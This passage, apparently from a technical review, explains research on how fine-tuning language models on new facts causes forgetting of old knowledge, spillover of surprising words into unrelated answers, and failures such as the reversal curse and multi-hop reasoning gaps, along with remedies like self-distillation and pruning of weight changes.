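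Kaplan and colleagues next asked which weights were responsible. Language models are usually transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between words, so that by the end of "Which country is Milan located in?" the model can draw on "Milan". Feed-forward layers process the information at each word separately, and earlier research suggests they hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers trained some of the weights and froze the rest:

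| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only the matrices leading into the feed-forward units | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Only the matrices leading out of them | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it forgot, whichever weights were trained. Training only the attention layers protects old knowledge because the model hardly learns the new facts. This suits a developer who wants to change the style of the answers, but it doesn't help with adding facts. It may not protect old knowledge in every model. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that restricting training to the attention block wasn't enough to prevent forgetting,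 so they had to train only one of its matrices.

### Guessing, limited capacity and interference

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put forward the guessing explanation in a 2023 talk. When the model already knows the answer in a training example, training rewards it for retrieving that answer. When it doesn't know the answer, as with the name of Velmora's mayor, training rewards it for producing a plausible name without knowing whether it is right, and over thousands of examples this becomes a habit.

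Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made this idea precise in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its error by learning one blind guess for all of them, the mix of answers that fits them best on average. They tested this with multiple-choice questions, where the right answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar training questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the fine-tuned model came to choosing B half the time and C the other half.

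Reinforcement learning can create the same habit of guessing. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3. A random guess among four options therefore averaged −1.75 points, which is better than the score for refusing, and the model learned to guess. When a refusal scored 0, it learned to refuse. If guessing also explains why models lose facts they knew, the damage should appear whenever the training data contains unknown facts, whatever those facts are about.

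According to the capacity explanation, models forget because a fixed number of weights can store only so much. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Developers now train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a training budget, so some may be nearly full. Marek and colleagues pretrained two very small models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier outputs. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. If lack of room causes the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the losses should be spread broadly over what the model knows and grow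 with the number of new facts.

The interference explanation comes from the small networks, in which the facts at risk are those whose representations overlap with those of the new facts. A million new facts could be harmless if they resembled nothing the model knew, while a few thousand similar ones could do a lot of damage. All three explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results when the number of new facts stays the same and only the names in them change.

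### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They used the same question, choice of countries and training procedure for both kinds of name, and varied the number of places from a thousand to a million.

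The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. A million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4.

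This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause here. A random identifier takes at least as much capacity to store as a recombined name, so a full model should forget as much when it learns either. Capacity can still matter in other cases, since Marek and colleagues' tiny, saturated model had to lose old knowledge.

The result also counts against the simplest version of the guessing explanation, in which any unknown fact teaches the model to guess everywhere. It fits better with Kang and colleagues' version, in which the model guesses when a question looks unfamiliar, as a question about Loc_fcfb46ee would. The model could learn to guess about such strings and still answer normally about Milan. The identifiers may also be recognizable as a separate kind of input, which the model could handle separately for reasons other than low overlap.

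Two intermediate conditions go some way towards answering this. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each recombined name with tokens from random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Forgetting |
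|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting increases with overlap at every step. The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so the damage can't have caused them. French found the same relationship in a much smaller network.

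### How overlap carries an error from one fact to another

A simple model of memory shows why overlap should matter. Suppose each subject has a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents its name, and each answer has a direction *u*, also a list of numbers. The network stores its facts in one matrix of weights, *W*, which is the sum of the products *u k*ᵀ for every fact. To look up Milan, the network multiplies *W* by Milan's key, scores each answer by comparing its direction with the result, and returns the answer with the highest score.

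Now the network takes one gradient step on a new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues show that the step adds this to the matrix:

η (*u*_Greece − *ū*) *k*_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probability the network currently gives each answer for Bergadena. If someone now asks about Milan, the network multiplies this addition by Milan's key too. The score of any answer *y* for Milan therefore changes by

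η × [*u*_y · (*u*_Greece − *ū*)] × [*k*_Bergadena · *k*_Milan]

or step size × answer term × key overlap. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which for keys of length 1 gives their cosine similarity. Milan enters the formula only through the overlap, which is why orthogonal patterns don't interfere.

Suppose the only possible answers are Italy and Greece, their directions are orthogonal and of length 1, and the network initially gives them equal probability for Bergadena. Then *ū* is halfway between the two directions, and the answer term is +0.5 for Greece and −0.5 for Italy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.71, one step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.0355 and lowers Italy's by the same amount, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.071. If the initial lead was 1, one such step on each of 15 name-like Greek towns is enough to change the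 network's answer for Milan to Greece, compared with 23 towns if the overlap is 0.45.

In the experiment the new places were spread over many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancelled. What remains is like a random walk, which tends to drift further the more steps it takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the probability of forgetting a fact depends on

*m* / (η √(*S*/*d*))

where *m* is the right answer's original lead, *d* is the number of entries in each key, and *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new facts. The smaller this ratio, the likelier the fact is to be lost. Facts with a small lead should therefore go first, and they did. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, against 13 for HighlyKnown facts measured the same way.

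The formula can rank the four kinds of name, but it can't predict how much damage each one does. Even random identifiers have a cosine of 0.45 with real cities, so a million of them give an *S* of about 200,000 (a million times 0.45²), while 10,000 recombined names give about 5,000. The formula implies that the identifiers should do far more damage, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the recombined names.

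One possible reason is that much of the 0.45 reflects a component shared by nearly all the model's representations. Palit, Draye and colleagues analysed a similar memory in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) and found that changes passing through such a component largely cancel when the new answers cover the whole range of possible answers, as the countries did here. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, although fine-tuning changes them.

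### Penalising changed answers instead of changed weights

If interference causes the forgetting, a method that blocks interference should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained on the full mixture of known and unknown facts, penalizing the model when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning.

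Methods that restrict the weights did much worse. A penalty on distance from the saved weights left held-out accuracy at 80.9%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes more heavily in weights that seem important for old facts, reached 82.6%. LoRA, which limits training to a small set of added weights, reached 83.4%. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

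The formula for a single step suggests why. The size of the weight change depends on the learning rate, the answer term and the length of the new key, but not on that key's overlap with old keys. A change that ruins the model's answer about Milan can therefore be exactly as large as one that leaves old answers intact, and penalising the size of weight changes restrains both equally. Self-distillation instead penalises changes in the scores of answers, which is where the damage occurs.

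The penalty applies only to training examples, but it also protects facts that never appear in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues explain that held-out places have representations similar to those of the training places, so keeping the answers stable for one group also keeps them stable for the other. Two further results support this. Penalising changes only in the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, while penalising changes in 76 random tokens had no effect. So the important thing is to preserve the probabilities the model assigns to plausible answers, such as the likeliest countries for a town with an Italian-sounding name.

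The representations of held-out places also moved during training, by about 5% when the new places had random identifiers and by 11% when they had recombined names. With self-distillation, the shift for recombined names was only about 5%.

Marek and colleagues found that a similar penalty works on text the model generates for itself. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, an instruction-tuned Llama model produced passages much like pretraining data. Penalizing changes in its predictions on these passages while it learned a hardware programming language almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge tests. This makes interleaving practical for developers without access to the original pretraining data. In other versions of self-distillation, the copy has the new fact in its input, so training the model to match the copy teaches it the fact as well as limiting forgetting.

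### Attention to the name in the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined the model's internals for signs of the damage. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught the model about 2,000 of them through many reworded biographies, and used half of these 2,000 for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which every fact of one kind, such as the university, was unknown and the other three kinds were known. Accuracy on test questions about that kind of fact fell by more than half. The loss was much smaller when some known facts of that kind stayed in the training set, as one would expect if known examples act as interleaving.

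The researchers then measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name as it began its answer. This attention fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and accuracy fell with it. Because attention weights add up to one, the rest of the question received more attention. A model that uses the name less tends to give an answer that suits the question in general, such as a common university.

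Weaker attention may not cause the errors. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' output, accuracy on real-world questions improved, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further. Kaplan and colleagues found just as much forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers. The damage can therefore occur without changes to the attention weights, although the attention pattern may still shift because its inputs change.

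To test what kind of similarity spreads the damage, Dang and colleagues also rewrote their reasoning questions to vary wording and meaning separately. Learning unknown facts through the original questions lowered scores by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words. Kaplan and colleagues' recombined names likewise share pieces of spelling with real ones. "Overlap" in these experiments may therefore reflect shared tokens more than shared meaning, so checking only related topics may miss some of a fine-tuned model's errors.

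### Erased or out of reach

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter version of Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning test. They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people, and it answered nearly all the questions about the other half correctly. When they did this at the end of the fine-tuning, it still got 96% right. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

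Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model had lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and that the earliest layers play a large part in this. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, but most of the loss remained.

Palit and colleagues taught a small transformer two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers came only from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. Because A never reappeared in training, the recovery must have come from knowledge that had survived the collapse.

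At first, training on the new facts moves all the representations in the same direction, towards B's list of answers. This hides A's answers but barely changes the positions of A's facts relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this common shift interferes, and training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, each old fact also drifts in its own direction, and this drift builds up. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

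They found signs of the same mechanism in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. They used singular value decomposition to find the strongest component of each matrix of weight changes, then removed it. This restored most of the lost facts but erased some of the new ones, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. With training alone, the old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their makers. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift stays useful to the model and training never reverses it.

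Kaplan and colleagues' 15-point loss looks more like the slow decline than the collapse. Their new answers came from the same countries as the old ones, which led to steady forgetting with no recovery in Palit and colleagues' experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of held-out places moved relative to one another instead of shifting together. They acknowledge that some of the knowledge may still be recoverable. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, adding a small batch of known facts at the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, even for kinds of fact the batch didn't include.

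A wrong answer doesn't reliably show that a model lacks a fact, even when the model hasn't just been fine-tuned on new facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. Some facts that Gekhman and colleagues' method labels Unknown may therefore already be in the model, and tests that require an immediate answer may overstate how much knowledge fine-tuning destroys.

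### From quiz questions to real training data

Developers seldom fine-tune on thousands of bare facts. To see whether the same thing happens with ordinary data, Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training.

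These numbers come from 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. Standard fine-tuning left the model only 2.6 points worse than it was before. The model's responses were about as good with self-distillation as with standard fine-tuning, and slightly worse with attention-only training.

Ordinary training data can also encourage guessing. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took about 3,500 crowd-written conversations and removed every claim that the model to be trained couldn't consistently recall, roughly a fifth of the factual claims. They asked the fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%, and the number of refusals rose from 4 to 252. But the total number of supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, so the model had become more willing to admit ignorance without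 gaining knowledge. Unknown facts in training data can therefore encourage guessing about things the model never knew and also interfere with things it did know, and a single measure of "hallucination" combines the two effects.

Most of these experiments used small models. Learning the unknown facts left held-out accuracy about 18 points below the control without them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 11 to 12 points below it in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Larger size may help, but results from so few sizes can't show how a model a hundred times larger would behave. Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is still much smaller than the largest models.

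The facts were also unusually simple. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments, each was a single question with a short answer, and knowing one didn't help with any other. They chose such facts so that an improvement on one couldn't hide damage to another. A company manual or a month of news describes the same people and products many times, in sentences that support and explain one another. This overlap might make the new facts easier to fit into what the model already knows, or it might repeatedly push the same weights in the same direction.

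## How one surprising sentence spreads to unrelated answers

Teaching a model thousands of facts at once shows how much it forgets, but not what effect each fact had. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) taught models one short text at a time and checked whether a word from it turned up in answers where it didn't belong. They call this spillover "priming", after the psychological effect in which seeing one thing changes how a person responds to the next. They found that the probability a model gave to a single word before training on a text predicted how far that text would spread.

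### The texts and the two scores

Sun and colleagues created Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from true facts to words in random order. One true text ends with the fact that most states require teachers to have a degree. In one false text, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, and its needle points toward the nearest haggis.

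Each text had its own training run. While a model trained on other material in batches of eight examples, the researchers replaced one example in each batch with the text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model prompts on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and recorded the probability of the keyword as the next word. Two scores summarise the results:

priming = average over test prompts *T* of P_after(keyword | *T*) / P_before(keyword | *T*)

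memorisation = P_after(keyword | *C*) / P_before(keyword | *C*)

Here *C* is the part of the training text before the keyword, and P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after it learns the text. For example, if the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 1,000.

A ratio like this can be large even if the keyword remains very rare, so the researchers also let the model continue the prompts freely. They confirmed that higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword.

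### Vermilion sand

One of the texts starts with hurricanes, moves into fantasy and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. It has nothing to do with sand, skin or water. After training on this text, the model gave vermilion as the colour of all three. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Some of these answers replaced ones the model had previously given with high certainty, such as grey for sand.

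The keyword still spread to prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but much less. This is expected if the spread depends on overlap with the training text, since a prompt that asks for a colour resembles the end of that text more than a prompt that asks for a country does. When the model learned two texts on different themes at the same time, each text's keyword spread about as much as when the model learned that text alone.

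### A threshold near one in a thousand

Before training, Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text, including its length, its reading difficulty, the model's overall loss on it, and the keyword's probability and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words). The keyword's probability predicted spillover most reliably. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread, while those above it spread very little.

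The relationship appeared within each keyword's group of 110 texts. All the texts in a group share the same test prompts, and therefore the same starting probabilities, so differences in their scores must come from what the training did. Without this comparison, the result could have been an artifact of how the score is built, because a word that starts with a low probability can increase by a larger factor.

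It also held in every model the researchers tried: two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions (FLAN), Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. It appeared in PaLM 2 during both fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions and continued pretraining on Wikipedia.

Keyword probability still predicted spillover when the researchers spaced out the presentations of a text to as few as one every 50 batches. With one presentation every 20 batches, three were enough for the pattern to appear. This may not count against the prediction that interleaving protects old knowledge, because the material between presentations was general instructions, few of which would have concerned the colours of sand or water. In the small network, the replay that mattered was of related items. When Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on varying amounts of new knowledge, the best results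 came from mixing the new facts with ones the model already knew.

Most facts that people want to add fall below the threshold. A model that has never encountered Velmora will assign almost any particular name for its mayor a probability far below one in a thousand, so learning "Ida Kronholt" could spill over into unrelated answers even though nothing about her is unusual.

### Why a surprising word might spread further

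One explanation is that training must change a word's odds more when the word is surprising. Raising a word's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 multiplies its odds by 9, while raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 multiplies them by about 100,000. A word's score works like the logarithm of its odds, and under the overlap formula, part of each change in that score carries over to similar prompts. If half the change carries over to the prompt about sand, the word's odds there rise 3-fold in the first case and about 316-fold in the second.

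This calculation gives the right direction but no threshold, since spillover should grow smoothly as the starting probability falls. It also implies that, if overlap is similar across texts, the ones a model memorises most strongly should spread the most. Sun and colleagues found that over the first five training steps, memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The link also differed significantly in FLAN, which has the same architecture as PaLM 2, so a model's earlier training must affect how its new knowledge spreads. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

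They also put each text in the model's input instead of training on it. The relationship between surprise and spillover was then much weaker, even though the prompt told the model to accept the story as true and draw consequences from it. Most of the effect therefore depends on changing the weights.

### Ordinary, conflicting and scrambled facts

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggests that factors besides surprise also matter. The researchers invented five facts that conflict with common knowledge and wrote at least 200 rewordings of each. They paired every fact with a mundane text that used the same keywords sensibly and another that put the fact's words in random order. They added these texts to the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model.

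One invented fact was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. After learning it, the model used 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travel and their DNA content. The mundane and scrambled versions caused significantly less spillover, and the model forgot them sooner. It still retained the conflicting facts 10,000 training steps after last seeing them. As few as ten presentations were enough for it to retain some of a fact's keywords that long.

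The mundane result is easy to explain, because sensible sentences make their keywords more predictable. The scrambled result is more puzzling. The next word in a scrambled sentence should be at least as hard to predict, so if surprise alone mattered, the spillover should be wide. Overlap may explain the difference. A scrambled sentence probably produces internal activity unlike that of any normal question. Similarly, training on places with names like Loc_fcfb46ee did little harm to what a model knew about Milan. If this explanation is right, a text affects unrelated answers when it is surprising and also resembles the questions people ask, but five facts are too few to establish that.

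### Rewriting the text

If low probability causes spillover, making the keyword more predictable should reduce the spillover. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with stepping-stone augmentation, in which Gemini rewrote texts so that they led up to the keyword through a related idea. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first described the banana as a bright red-orange, so "vermilion" was no longer very surprising when it appeared as the more accurate term.

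Applying the method to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Extreme scores tend to fall when measured again, but this can't explain the whole drop, because plain rewording and adding consequences of the claim both reduced priming less in PaLM 2.

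This is good evidence that the keyword's probability matters, since the intervention changed that probability while keeping the claim the same. It is weaker evidence that the model's other answers became more accurate. The score counts only the keyword, so it would not count the error if the model started calling sand "red-orange" instead of "vermilion". The researchers suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms.

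### Discarding the largest weight changes

The second remedy leaves the text alone and edits the result of training:

1. Save the weights before the model sees the text.
2. Train as usual for 20 batches.
3. Subtract the saved weights from the new ones to find how much each weight changed.
4. Undo the largest 8% of the changes and keep the rest.

The usual practice is to keep the largest changes, since earlier work had found that the few largest are enough to preserve what a model has learned on a task. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, both the memorised text and the spillover survived. They then tried keeping only lower-ranked slices and noticed less spillover, which gave them the idea of dropping the top. In PaLM 2, dropping the top 4% had little effect, but dropping the top 8% cut the median priming score by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted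 Wikipedia text as well as before. Priming fell by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama.

Nobody has explained why this works. The largest changes may push the model towards the keyword on every similar prompt, while many smaller ones tie the keyword to the particular text. Palit and colleagues recovered lost facts by removing the strongest component of the weight changes, which may have worked in a similar way.

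The 2024 study used the opposite procedure for a different purpose, which was to remove the false fact altogether. Every 500 steps, the researchers discarded the smallest 85% of the accumulated changes, which erased the fact and largely preserved the fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because the fact appeared only once every 25 to 800 steps in the 2024 study, while the later experiment included the text in every batch. Most of the fact's traces in the 2024 study were therefore probably small compared with those of the main task. A developer would need to know how often an unwanted text occurred before choosing which changes to discard.

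### New facts and contradictions

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether surprising facts also cause more forgetting in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which is a separate question from whether a new word spreads to other answers. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. Some of the additions were about invented subjects, for example that Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan. Others contradicted facts the model had learned.

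After ordinary fine-tuning on non-contradictory facts, the smallest GPT-2 still got about 93% of the 2,000 original facts right. Contradictions did far more damage, and as few as 10 to 100 of them brought accuracy on unrelated facts below 60%. Full fine-tuning on contradictions took twice as many passes as on non-contradictory facts, but the extra training doesn't explain all the damage. With LoRA, the training settings were the same for both kinds of fact, and the models still lost the old facts even though they learned the contradictions less well.

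This matches the penguin, which the small network also learned slowly and with more damage to its other knowledge. The location of the damage fits less well, because it reached facts unrelated to the contradictions. But all the facts were short statements in similar formats, and Dang and colleagues found that shared wording spreads damage more than shared meaning does. The models had also learned the original facts only recently, so those facts may have been more fragile than knowledge from pretraining.

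A model can give an answer a low probability for two reasons. It gives "Ida Kronholt" a low probability as the mayor of Velmora because it spreads probability across many names. It gives "Sydney" a low probability as the capital of Australia because it puts nearly all the probability on "Canberra". *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls cases of the second kind confident conflicts and identifies them as a primary source of catastrophic forgetting. Its method distinguishes the two by entropy, which is high for the mayor and low for the capital. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, entropy alone predicted spillover less reliably than probability did. An arbitrary fact may therefore spill over as readily as a contradiction while doing less harm to existing knowledge. It can still do some harm, since unknown facts caused forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments without contradicting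 anything.

Developers can check for both problems before they train. Measuring a keyword's probability takes one pass through the model. Clemente and colleagues' simple classifiers used a pretrained model's activations and gradients to sort facts into familiar, new and contradictory, with about 95% accuracy.

### The same damage in continued pretraining

Spillover followed the same pattern during continued pretraining on Wikipedia, so it can't be a peculiarity of training on questions and answers. Dang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about forgetting. They continued pretraining models that had learned about invented people, using strings of questions and answers in which one kind of fact was new. When the new facts were birth years, accuracy on the birth years of people the model already knew was 56%, compared with 66% when all the training facts were known.

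The gap became much larger when Dang and colleagues cut the batch size from 16 to 1, with accuracies of 2% and 42%. It also grew with shorter passages or ten times as much data. All three changes increase the number of weight updates, which they consider the most likely cause.

Neither experiment reproduces the original pretraining conditions. Sun and colleagues' text made up an eighth of every batch that contained it. In pretraining, a batch contains a vast number of other sentences, many of which use the same words normally, so one strange sentence has far less influence on any single training step.

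## Facts that are memorised but cannot be used in reasoning

A model can memorise a new fact without damaging what it already knew and still be unable to reason with it. Most fine-tuning experiments on forgetting would miss this failure, called isolation, because they count a fact as learned once the model can answer the question it was trained on.

### The reversal curse

The best-known example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts, each in 30 wordings, about invented celebrities such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne. When every training sentence put the description before the name, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but produced the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When training put the name first, the model was right 50% of the time in the trained direction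 and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

Larger models, more data and further rewordings in the same order made no difference. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders did not help either. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence that is in its input.

The simple memory that explained interference also suggests why this happens. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece stores the answer "Greece" under Bergadena's key, but it stores nothing under Greece's key and doesn't make "Bergadena" a more likely answer to any question. The reverse fact needs its own entry, which training creates only if the model has to predict "Bergadena" from "Greece".

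*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found much the same in transformers. Training the model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence reduces the reversal curse. But when next-token training with masking never hid the first of the two names, accuracy on reversals fell to 0%. Even when reversal worked, the model's representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts.

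The reversal curse is now much weaker for facts from pretraining. In 2023 GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. On a different test, Calderon and colleagues found that without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could pick out correct answers they failed to produce.

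Those facts came from Wikipedia, and a model's training data may have included many of them in both orders. Facts added by fine-tuning still show the reversal curse. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reused the invented celebrities and found that a fine-tuned model failed completely on reversals, even with several attempts per question. Training the model to reason before answering helped somewhat, but putting the facts in its input worked best.

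### Reciting two facts without joining them

Reversal involves a single fact, whereas most reasoning combines several. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested combinations of real facts from a biomedical database and an academic database. They fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts at once. Each fact was written as one question and answer. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of these questions.

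The harder test required models to chain facts together. For example, a model practised naming a protein found in the embryo (IGFBP3) and a drug that targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). It then had to name a drug that targets a protein found in the embryo. After 50 passes, the models recalled 97–100% of the single facts but answered only 5–18% of the chaining questions correctly, and larger models did little better.

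The models scored far higher, at 77–98%, when asked which protein carries both of two drugs. But the correct answer was the same one they had been trained to give for each drug separately, so they could answer correctly without combining facts.

The Qwen models' results on the biomedical facts also show what happens when a model writes out the two steps before answering:

| Model | Single facts recalled | Chaining, direct answer | Chaining, steps written out | Chaining, best patch |
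|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |

The largest model's score more than tripled when it wrote out the steps. It could often retrieve the two facts one after the other, but not within a single pass through its layers. The last column comes from an experiment on why the single pass fails.

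### Moving a representation between layers

A transformer passes its representation of each word up through a stack of layers. To answer a chaining question directly, it must get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 in one layer and use that result to find the drug in a later one. If the first result isn't available at the layer where the second lookup takes place, the model can't return to that layer to try again.

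Dai and colleagues looked for the missing result with a method they call self-patching:

1. Give the fine-tuned model a chaining question, and save its representation of the first entity ("embryo") at every layer.
2. Run the same question again. At one layer, replace the representation of "embryo" with the copy saved from another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check the answer.
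4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The procedure adds no outside information, because the model produced every representation while reading the same question. If moving one of these representations corrects the answer, the model probably had the fact, but not in a place where it could use it.

Patching raised chaining accuracy to between 18% and 54%, depending on the model and database. It worked best when it moved a representation from a late layer back to a middle one, or from an early layer forward to a middle one. The late-to-middle patches make sense because they let the middle layers use a result that first arrived too late. That doesn't explain the early-to-middle patches, which skip layers instead of repeating them. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact in both early and late layers, but that the stored fact isn't aligned with the computation in the middle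 layers.

The patching figures are an upper bound because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs, and nobody could pick the right one without already knowing the answer.

With so many attempts, some successes will be luck. As a control, the researchers inserted the representation from an unrelated question, which gave only 15–19% on the Qwen models. But they inserted it only into the layer it came from, which allows 36 attempts instead of 1,296, so the control probably understates the role of luck.

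In a second, more convincing check, the researchers took the representation of "embryo" from the practised question about the protein and inserted it into the chaining question. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked (correlation 0.80), as expected if patching moves the memorised fact.

### Why learning stops once recall is perfect

To see how a fact spreads during training, Dai and colleagues ran separate experiments in which a model learned only the facts behind one question. Around the time the model memorised them, some patches began to let it answer correctly, although it still failed without one. In successful runs, the set of working patches kept growing until the model could answer without a patch. In the other runs, the set stopped growing before that point.

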